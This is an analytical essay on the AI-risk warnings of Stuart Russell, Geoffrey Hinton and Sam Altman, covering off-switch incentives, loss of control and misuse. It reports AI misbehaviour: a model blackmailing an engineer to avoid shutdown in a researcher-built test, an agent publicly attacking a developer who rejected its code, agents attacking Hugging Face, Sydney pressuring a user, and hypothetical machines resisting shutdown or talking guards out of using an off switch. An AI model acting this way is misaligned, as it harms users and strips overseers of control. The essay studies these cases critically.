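Designers can't avoid this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. In the paper's simulations, the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. The method therefore depends on the machine having about the right amount of uncertainty, which is hard to achieve and hard to check from outside.

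### Machines that are certain, and machines that nobody designed

The obvious objection to Russell's remedy, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that a machine certain of its aims gains nothing by deferring to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem and see it as a reason not to build such machines. They also note that even a machine that knows perfectly what its owner wants may lack some fact that she has, and could do something she knows to be disastrous.

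That reply works for a machine that has only begun to learn what people want. But the machine is supposed to keep learning, and its uncertainty shrinks as it does. The paper's graphs show its incentive to defer falling to zero along with its uncertainty. That would be harmless if the machine had learned correctly, but if it had become sure of something false, its owner would find the machine hard to correct.

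Another weakness the paper acknowledges is that the person at the switch is the game's only source of information about what the action is worth. If there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. The game also covers just one decision, whereas a real system makes many.

A more basic objection is that nobody builds today's models this way. The proof assumes a robot that already aims at the human's good, and chatbot companies don't know how to give a model that aim. They also don't write down a fixed objective like checkmate, so Russell's diagnosis may not apply to chatbots at all.

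Russell told the senators that the situation with chatbots was worse, because "we don't even know what their objectives are". A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by imitating human writing. People write with goals in mind, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect that a model would learn these goals as separate modes, much as it learns separate languages. He thought something in a conversation could then switch one on. The goals could conflict, so a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

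Russell's example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Russell thought something had activated the "marry me" goal. He was guessing, because he had just called the system impenetrable, and he said only that models "may be" forming objectives. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem by limiting each conversation to five prompts. Sydney therefore supports the claim that models can pick up aims nobody chose more than the claim that people cannot stop them.

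Russell conceded in a footnote that the technology for his remedy was "far from sufficiently well developed" for a regulator to require it. He counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is already in use, as a special case of his approach, though a poor one. In this method, people rank a chatbot's answers, and the system learns their preferences from the rankings. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports him saying in January 2026 that developers grow their models rather than design them, and that training by approval and disapproval, as with a dog, lets far too much through.

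Newer models fit the original diagnosis better, because developers now also train them by rewarding success on tasks where a computer can check the result. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels summarises Russell's view that such models will do whatever it takes to reach their objective. A programmer who rewards a model for passing a set of tests is in Midas's position, because the tests never cover everything the programmer wants from the software.

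Russell still supports the remedy. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), which reports on an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he proposed in November that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals. He added that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests before those of the individual user. This is harder than the robot's task in the game, because the robot serves one human with a single set of wishes, while people disagree about a great deal.

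### Weapons that do what their owners want

Russell's best-known argument is about machines that act against their owners, but he has also campaigned for years against lethal autonomous weapons, even ones that obey their owners. According to DLD's conference biography, *Stuart Russell*, he is working to ban them. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones, each with face recognition and a small explosive charge, work exactly as intended when unknown attackers send swarms of them to murder politicians and students.

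That makes it a clearer warning about misuse than the sentence on weapons in the 2014 article. Better alignment would not help the victims, because the drones already do what their owners want.

In his testimony, Russell said that many AI researchers wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He thought the ban should cover civilian life too, and gave the example of a door camera with a gun to deter intruders. The simplest rule he could think of was that no computer should control a device built to injure people. He admitted that a general ban on such weapons seemed politically difficult. He thought keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons was more achievable, because the United States and China had both said it should have no part in them.

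He also gave the senators a biological example, an exercise at MIT in which students asked chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The exercise showed how easily a beginner could get this information, but it did not test whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

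By November 2026, Russell was warning that within a year open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people, Daily Baltic reports. Users can remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons, and nobody can recall software once it has spread. He suggested building a security lock into the chips instead.

Russell's own safety method depends on developers wanting to use it. Near the end of his 2023 testimony, he pointed out that neither it nor the other methods he had listed would help if "bad actors" deliberately ran a highly capable but unsafe system for their own ends. Such misuse could lead to loss of control, because the people who started the system might be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

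### Germany and India, 2026

Russell sounded more alarmed in his public statements in 2026. In February he told the news agency AFP that the heads of the big AI companies were in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). At a summit in India the same month, he said, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control," according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*.

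His example was an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. This one had submitted code to a Python software project. When a volunteer developer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of bias and ego, and later took the post down. The incident is weak support for the sentence it illustrated, because poor supervision of an agent doesn't show that nobody could stop it.

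In June he gave an interview to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. The wire report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) led with his statement that humanity was losing control of the technology. osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, a fuller account in English, reports him saying that developers no longer know what goals their systems have or how the systems will pursue them. He said that if people tried to switch off machines more capable than themselves, the machines would have every incentive to resist, as in the coffee robot example, and might even need to eliminate us.

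He also described how a machine might take control, which Hawking had explained only by an intelligence explosion. Hitler could speak into only one microphone at a time, Russell said, whereas an AI system could talk to billions of people at once. It could act in the physical world through millions of robots, semi-autonomous weapons or biological laboratories. He didn't estimate how hard any of these routes would be. He called loss of control highly probable if companies go on to build superintelligence without aligning it, understanding it or guaranteeing its safety, but he thought there was still time to prevent it.

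In November Russell was back in India for a summit in New Delhi. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his argument that this survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to act against people pre-emptively if they faced a general threat. Later that month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) discussed his question about who stays in control as agents gain autonomy. It said his warning "rings true" given events at OpenAI and Anthropic. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that both companies had said in July that some of their models had acted on their own.

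The survival instinct argument differs from the coffee robot argument. In 2016 Russell and his co-authors wrote that a machine's incentive to preserve itself follows from having a task to finish, not from a "built-in instinct". In the New Delhi version, the machine copies the instinct from people. If that is right, making the machine uncertain about people's wishes may not be enough to remove the instinct, since a copied habit could persist even where it serves no goal. But developers might be able to train a habit away, whereas a subgoal would return whenever it helped with the task.

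### What changed after 2014

Russell's 2023 testimony to senators differs most from the 2014 article on timing. The article treated whether anyone can control AI as a long-term question. In 2023 Russell still thought that several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, and that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce human-level AI. He told the senators that language models couldn't even add long numbers correctly. But he refused to guess when the breakthroughs would come. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

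By the summer of 2026, Russell was saying on a podcast that the newest reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". Gardels, who reports the conversation, goes a little further than Russell does, under a headline saying that AI has entered the "loss-of-control transition". This is Russell's term for the point after which people no longer have a say in what happens. In the passage Gardels quotes, Russell describes that point as still to come. Most people he talks to think we have passed an earlier point, when the time left before losing control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to keep it.

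Russell's requests have also grown, from more research in 2014 to a pause in development and proof of safety before release. His own argument makes that proof difficult, because a safety standard is one more objective that somebody has to write down completely. In January 2026 he admitted to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly simple to define for an aeroplane.

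Other parts of the warning have hardly changed. Russell reused the aliens from the 2014 article in *Human Compatible*. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts that the aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. In 2023 Russell told the senators that humanity was back at its desk and had read the message. He also still held, as Hawking had in 2015, that people should fear machines' competence. He wrote that a chess player loses to a better program whether or not the program is conscious, although films present machine consciousness as the danger.

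Russell also has not found a way to keep control of AI that is ready to use. According to osna.fm, he said in the June interview that working out the safeguards might take up to a decade.

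## Hinton: people misusing AI, and AI taking over

Hinton joined the public warnings nine years after the 2014 article, and most people first heard of his fears when he left Google in the spring of 2023. CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* reported that he left to talk about the technology's potential dangers. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that Hinton had told *The New York Times* he resigned so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google.

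Hinton later gave a more ordinary account of why he left Google, printed in full in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He was 75, the age at which he had always planned to retire, and "was leaving Google anyway". He chose the timing so that he could speak freely to the newspaper on 1 May without involving his employer, but he was not a whistleblower. In the same interview he said that Google had behaved fairly responsibly while he was there. It had built good chatbots early and kept them from the public, though partly to protect its search business.

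The press also emphasized Hinton's regret. Daniel reported that he regretted much of his work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, later described him as walking out of Google saying that he regretted his life's work. Hinton told Zhao that he felt no guilt, because he hadn't known of the risks, and that he would do the same again with the same knowledge. He was sorry only that AI was arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn to live with it. He thought the field would have taken "a week or two" longer without him.

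In May 2023 Hinton warned about both misuse and loss of control. On misuse, he told the BBC about a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots become tools for seeking power, and said it was hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from using them. His warning about loss of control, at an MIT conference the same week, did not depend on a bad actor directing the systems. He said AI systems would learn to manipulate people by reading every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli, and that even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

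Daniel also reports that Hinton had no solution and was not sure one existed. He called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic", because China would carry on if the United States stopped. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

### The urgent danger and the unfamiliar one

Looking back, Hinton told Zhao that the risks from people misusing AI were "more urgent", but that he had wanted to warn about AI taking over. Misuse is urgent because it has already started. He thought takeover needed a warning because people didn't understand that an AI cleverer than they are might not need them.

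He made the same distinction in an interview for Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. He said bad actors already use AI for fake videos and cyberattacks, and may soon use it to make viruses. He called this risk "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". This is almost exactly the distinction between misuse and loss of control, which Hinton states more plainly than Hawking or Wilczek did.

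He also thinks the two dangers need different remedies. Publishers might defeat fake videos by signing their genuine ones, much as early printers put their names on their books, but signatures would do nothing about the other problems. And governments will not cooperate on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, he told Zhao, because they want to use these against each other. No government wants AI to take over, so on that subject the United States and China have the same interest. (Engineered viruses are an exception. They are a form of misuse, but governments agree in not wanting them to be easy to make.)

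Hinton therefore suggests that each country set up an institute with access to its best AI. The institutes would test ways to stop an AI from seeking power, then share the methods without revealing how the AI works. This assumes, as Hinton believes, that making an AI safe is largely separate from making it clever. But training on human ratings made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful, and a government that found another method like that might prefer not to share it.

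The two dangers can also combine. In September 2026 Hinton said that someone like Vladimir Putin could give an AI a harmful goal (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). But he added that "even if it's not a bad actor", the AI might arrive at subgoals that made it want to get rid of people.

### Why a cleverer system might take over

Hinton's argument begins with how digital systems learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. A company can run thousands of identical copies of one network, have each copy study different material, and then average the changes. If one copy's reading would raise a connection by 0.4 and another's would lower it by 0.2, both copies raise it by 0.1, and each holds some of what the other read. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher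 has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to rebuild it from them. In 2023 Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them has learned it.

This explains how a model can know far more than any person, but not why it would reason better. Hinton gave a separate argument for that at a conference in New York in 2026. When a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes, the contradiction shows that something needs correcting, so the model can learn from it without new data. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated experts and then overtook them by generating its own training data. The comparison is a little generous, because the rules of Go determine who has won, but a contradiction doesn't show which of the two beliefs is wrong.

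Hinton argues that an AI would adopt survival as a subgoal, as Hawking did in 2015 and Russell did with his coffee robot example. He adds that an AI agent must be able to set its own subgoals to be useful. He thinks it will also try to gain control, because "that's the way to get stuff done".

Hinton told Zhao that survival had already appeared as a subgoal. An AI read that an engineer might switch it off and that he was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Hinton called this spontaneous. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, but researchers had made up the scenario and written the emails. The result is evidence that a model can choose blackmail when it is given the means, but much weaker evidence about what models do in ordinary work.

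The last step in Hinton's argument is that a less intelligent party rarely controls a more intelligent one. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he compared human oversight of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap could be much greater. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also quotes him saying that there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent party having control.

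Hinton told Zhao that an off switch would not help because the AI would talk its guard out of using it. It would say that if it were switched off, the electricity would fail and the world would starve. Disconnecting it from the internet would not help either, as long as it could speak. Hinton compared the AI to Donald Trump on 6 January 2021, who persuaded other people to enter the Capitol but did not enter it himself.

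This step is easier to dispute than the others. Few animals control cleverer ones, but people can design a superintelligence, choose its training and test it before release, which no animal has done with a cleverer one. A guard can also be ordered never to talk to the machine. Hinton's point would still apply to everyone else, because people will build a superintelligence to ask it things, and it could try to persuade them instead of the guard.

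### The carbon dioxide example

In an interview with *The Atlantic* in September 2026, Hinton imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. As Ma reports it, Hinton said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would work out that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world, and that killing them is probably not what they meant.

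The second half of the example seems to concede that one version of the Midas problem shrinks as machines improve, because a system that understands people will not take their words so literally. If understanding were all that mattered, today's chatbots would already avoid this version of the problem. It is also hard to imagine a machine intelligent enough to exterminate humanity but unable to understand that nobody had asked it to.

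An AI could understand what people want without caring about it, however, and Hinton's fear rests on that possibility. He said a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were human well-being, but at present the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He pointed to the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a task set by their own developers. In Toronto he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

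### An AI that cares as a mother does

Hinton thinks that if a much cleverer AI could always take over, there is no point in trying to make takeover impossible, and we should instead build an AI that doesn't want to take over. Since August 2025 he has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". The only case he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and he says evolution did a lot to make that possible. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it. He told Zhao that "we're the babies" in this comparison, whereas technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant who lets them take the credit.

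A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code and delete its maternal instinct. Hinton replies that most mothers would refuse to switch off their own instincts because they know the baby would suffer, and that an AI that cared about people would refuse for the same reason. If one AI mother went bad, he thinks only the other AI mothers could restrain it.

Hinton's remedy is very different from Russell's. Russell's machine would defer to people because it is unsure what they want, and its owner could still switch it off. Hinton accepts that people could not stop the AI, and hopes that it would never act against them.

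Hinton said in 2025 that he had held the idea for only a few months and had not read all the literature. Some of the best objections to it come from other remarks he has made.

The most practical problem is that nobody knows how to install the instinct. Developers can reward a model for answers that people like, a technique Paul Christiano helped invent. But Hinton, sharing a stage with Christiano in Toronto, said that this "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A model trained this way might sound caring because raters give caring answers high marks, and its answers alone would not show whether it cared.

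Hinton's argument that a mother would refuse to change also applies to bad parents. If an AI protects whatever it cares about, one with a slightly wrong instinct would protect that mistake. Its builders would have to get the instinct right before the system became too strong to correct, which is the difficulty the proposal was supposed to remove.

The comparison with a mother also raises the question of whose mother the AI would be. Hinton is scornful of the usual talk of aligning AI with human values, because people's values conflict. He compares the task to drawing one line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. An AI acting as a mother to eight billion people who disagree would face the same problem. Real mothers mostly solve it by favouring their own children, but an AI that favoured the citizens of the country that built it would frighten everyone else. Hinton told the New York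 audience that evolution had made humans loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe".

Caring for someone also does not mean obeying them. Parents often overrule small children for their own good, and do so less as the children grow up. Humanity would not catch up with a superintelligence in this way. Hinton more or less concedes the point, telling *The Atlantic* that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when that was essential to its task.

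The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the premise, writing in 2026 that language-model researchers "are NOT creating beings" but interactive fiction, which predicts what real beings would write. Lichtenberg quotes him and concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right.

Hinton believes that AIs are beings and are already conscious. He told Zhao that most people find this crazy. In his favourite example, a prism in front of a chatbot's camera makes its robot arm miss the object it is pointing at. When someone explains the trick, the chatbot says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

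The takeover argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, as Russell had pointed out with his chess program. Marcus's objection is a bigger problem for the maternal proposal, which asks for an AI that "genuinely cares". But an AI that reliably behaved as though it cared would be enough even for that proposal, if anyone could establish that the behaviour would last.

### What the 10% to 20% refers to

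Reports of Hinton's best-known statement agree that he puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, but differ on which disaster he means.

In 2025, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* described Hinton's estimate as the risk that AI will eventually take control. Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Rogelberg applied the same range to AI wiping out humans after superintelligence arrives, and Lichtenberg applied it to human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein put the estimate to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes the estimate in that exchange as the chance of societal collapse. A month later Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating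 alien beings’*, described it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades.

On 9 September 2026 Hinton also discussed the lower figure on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had said there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's report, Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate but added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. The ten-year limit was Coxon's, but The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) put Hinton's name to the question of whether AI could kill humans within a decade.

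| When | Reported by | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CBS News | AI takes control from humans | Eventually |
| March 2026 | Rogelberg | AI wipes out humans | After superintelligence arrives |
| June 2026 | Lichtenberg | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
| September 2026 | 凤凰网 | AI kills everyone (10% only) | Ten years, in the claim put to Hinton |
| September 2026 | Scribner | Societal collapse | None given |
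| October 2026 | Constantin | AI wipes out humanity | The coming decades |

The differences are large, because a society can collapse without dying out, and an AI could take control and leave people alive. Hinton's own worst case has humanity becoming "either extinct or irrelevant", and his best case, the AI mother, is also a kind of takeover. For takeover and extinction to be equally likely, either every takeover must end in extinction or people must also be able to die out in some other way. Misuse could be another way. On *Newsnight*, Hinton mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses among the ways extinction might happen, and a terrorist could use AI for either, so the figure for extinction may include some misuse as well.

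The period a probability covers matters just as much. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 10% chance per decade means about a 27% chance over 30 years (1 − 0.9³), while a 10% chance over 30 years means only about 3.5% per decade.

On *Newsnight*, Hinton also said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. His figure for the odds has stayed at 10% to 20%, although one would expect the odds for any fixed period to rise as the danger came closer. This suggests that he uses the figure to mean "too likely to ignore" rather than as the result of a calculation.

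Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his were a "wild guess", Scribner reports. He had told Zhao that everybody was "just making guesses", and that people confident of a good outcome and people confident of a bad one were equally crazy.

Hinton also compares predicting AI to driving in fog. Fog that hides 99% of a car's light at 100 yards hides 99.99% at 200, so a driver sees clearly up to a point and then sees nothing. He thinks the next year or two of AI are fairly clear, but five years is too far to predict and ten is "much too far". By that standard, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of human extinction within 30 years, and he would need a further argument for his remark on *Newsnight* that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

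### Huang's objection and the bus

Huang told Axios (2026) in July that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". In September, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reported that he called such predictions irresponsible. When Klein raised Hinton's estimate, Huang said it was "not grounded on science" or on research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. He said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and he thought such predictions did harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

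Huang is right about the number, and Hinton had told CNN much the same the month before. No one has a record of past superintelligences to calculate a rate from.

His point about Hinton's record is weaker. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which proved wrong because Hinton had expected AI to advance faster than it did. But Hinton has also underestimated AI's progress. He told Zhao that ten years earlier he would have said a chatbot able to answer any question at the level of a not very good expert was about 30 years away. These two errors are a reason to distrust his dates, but they don't show that he exaggerates.

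Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that the labs run on, told Klein that rogue agents are an engineering problem. He said developers have to isolate the agents they test and tell the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. The second requirement raises Russell's Midas problem, since nobody can list every forbidden method in advance. Huang also said that if the labs couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", which is a harsher remedy than Hinton usually asks for.

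Hinton answered in *The Guardian* on 13 October, the day he signed an open letter on containment. Constantin reports that Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk and denied predicting anything specific. He said that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

The bus comparison does not answer Huang, who wanted to know where the 10% came from. A bus company could count its crashes, but the 10% has no such record behind it. The comparison does show that the exact figure hardly matters, since few people would board at 2% either. To defend going ahead, Huang would have to show that the risk is close to zero, and "complete nonsense" is no better grounded in research than 10%.

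The comparison leaves out what the world would lose by refusing advanced AI, though. A passenger who refuses the bus is late for work, but a world without advanced AI would miss out on medical treatments and much else that Hinton himself expects from it. Individuals also can't escape the risk by refusing AI themselves, because a disaster would harm them too.

### From bad actors to profits

Hinton's emphasis has shifted since 2023, and during 2025 he talked more about money. He told CBS that AI companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any, and that they should use something "like a third" of their computing power for safety. That September he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers. Lichtenberg reports that he blamed this on capitalism, not AI. He told Zhao that in his worst case, mass unemployment in the West leads to unrest and then to fascism.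 He also said that a government that controls AI "finds it very easy to suppress political dissent".

Unemployment and surveillance do not involve a machine acting against its owner. Unemployment, which Hawking also discussed in 2015, is neither misuse nor loss of control. Surveillance is misuse, and it also concentrates power if it lets a government stay in office permanently.

Hinton connects profits with takeover because he thinks the race for money is one reason companies will build the wrong kind of AI. In New York in 2026, he said that competition between bands of apes produced creatures that were loyal to their own side and savage to the other, and that competition between companies to make the cleverest AI will probably produce something that isn't nice to people. He said someone who wanted a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer, while someone who cared about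 the future of humanity would try many approaches in the hope of making "better beings". He thought almost nobody was putting effort into that.

By the autumn of 2026 Hinton was again emphasizing takeover, now with a deadline for action. After briefing US senators in September, he said that Congress might have only a year left to act, and he compared the rules he wanted to those for testing new drugs. On 3 November *The Guardian* published another interview, in which he warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next. His example was a temporary blackout of financial or power systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Such an event would be much smaller than extinction, but people will be able to check whether it happens.

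He also said it might turn out that humanity would have been better off without AI. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted the remark in its headline and added that he was "saying what we’ve all been thinking". The remark is consistent with his telling Zhao that he would do the same again, because he was judging that choice by what he knew at the time.

At the Hinton Lectures the following week, he admitted that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The phrase "a three-year alarm bell" in Field's headline about the lectures refers to a warning by Christiano, who told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

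Hinton told Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an interview Channel 4 News published on 20 November, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. This time he gave no percentage. He thought people could still do much to prevent it, but were putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence.

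Kennedy also asked about Anthropic, which warns of the dangers but argues that it must keep developing AI in case China gets there first. Hinton was glad of the warnings but unconvinced by the argument, and wondered whether it would be better to "just try and slow everything down anyway". In May 2023, he had himself called a pause unrealistic because of China.

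## Altman: changing emphasis from 2015 to 2026

Altman began warning the public about AI before he joined the industry, unlike Hinton, who began as he left it. In early 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, he published two blog posts that are still among the bluntest things he has written about AI.

Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He thought the machine would more probably be indifferent to people than evil, and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of the resources people need. He compared this to the way we kill bacteria when we wash our hands, without wishing them ill.

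This is a warning about loss of control, based on the same argument from subgoals that Hawking gave Reddit users later that year, though Hawking used ants as his example where Altman used bacteria. Altman also expected people to make things worse. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a score it tries to raise, and he thought somebody would probably try "survive and reproduce". The builder would then have given the machine survival as a goal, so it would not need to arrive at it as a subgoal, much as Wilczek's armies give their soldiers aggression.

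Altman also speculated about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. One of his favourite explanations was that biological intelligence always creates machine intelligence, which wipes it out and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. That last step fits badly with the rest of the post. Machines that took over because they could use more resources ought to be easier to detect from a distance than the creatures they replaced.

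*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reprints the second post as well. In that post, Altman asked governments to prepare for two cases. In one, malevolent people misuse machine intelligence, for example to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control. In the other, which he called the "accident" case, people develop a superhuman machine that acts unpredictably. He expected the first serious dangers to involve people and machines working together. He also doubted that safeguards such as keeping the machine off any network would prevent more than honest errors, since "humans will always be the weak link".

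Altman already distinguished misuse from loss of control in 2015. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who now heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

In the same year, Altman reportedly said that AI will most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there will be great companies in the meantime. This remark is quoted far more often than either post, usually without the surrounding conversation, so its context is uncertain and it could easily have been a joke. Because it leaves out how the world would end, readers can't tell whether it refers to misuse or loss of control.

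When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman said in an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* that he feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. The world would be in a bad place, he thought, if that AI "goes off the rails or if Dr. Evil gets" it. He proposed having many AIs, which could work together against the occasional bad one. *Should AI Be Open* objects that both sides of the debate talk about who will "use" such a machine "as if it were a microwave". Many AIs might well stop one criminal's AI, but they would help less against a flaw in how developers train them, because they might all share it.

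### Senators, newspaper readers and bankers

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out the 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, though neither blog post mentions them. Altman replied that he expected AI to destroy some jobs and create better ones. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman said he most feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, which he said could happen in many ways.

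Altman went into more detail about job losses and chatbots that manipulate voters one at a time. The manipulation is misuse, because someone chooses to deceive the voters. Job losses, which Hawking also warned about, are neither misuse nor loss of control. Altman came closest to discussing loss of control when he proposed licensing powerful models and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

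In an essay on governing superintelligence published the same month, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever put much more weight on future systems. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their view that the systems they worried about would have "power beyond any technology yet created". They also wanted the public to set the limits and goals of such systems democratically. At a Bloomberg conference that summer, Altman said people should not trust him and that control of powerful models had to spread to everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

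By July 2024 Altman was asking which countries would control AI. Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* that Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that control of AI was the "urgent question of our time". The danger is that an authoritarian government could lead in AI and use it to stay in power or to dominate others. That would be concentration of power, and also misuse if the government used AI against its citizens. Better alignment would not help, as with the drones in Russell's film.

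In June 2025 Altman published a hopeful essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which concerns loss of control, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which exploits people's short-term preferences to the detriment of their long-term ones. Russell used almost the same example, and it has the same weakness here.

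The essay also describes a feedback loop. Weights & Biases' *Sam Altman Predicts the Shape of AI’s Future and the Road to Superintelligence* summarises Altman's view that AI was already making scientists two or three times as effective and helping to build better AI, an early version of self-improvement. Good had expected that loop to leave human intelligence far behind, but Altman presented it mainly as a reason to expect faster discoveries.

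### Three dangers, one of them without a villain

A month later, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation, Altman sorted the dangers himself. He described three.

In one scenario, a case of misuse, a hostile party gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has anything strong enough to defend itself with, and uses it to design a biological weapon, bring down the power grid or rob the financial system. In another, a case of loss of control, an AI resists when people try to switch it off. Altman called loss of control a grave concern, but said that the hostile party worried him more.

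The remaining danger Altman described was that AI might take over the world by accident, without rebelling. He mentioned young people who said they could not make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and doing what it advised. He also imagined a president of the United States who could do no better than follow an AI's recommendations, without really understanding them. He later called this a gradual handover.

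Gradual handover differs from misuse because the harm doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions, and from rebellion because the AI only answers questions. The president can still ignore the advice and the teenager can still close the app, but they have less and less reason to do so.

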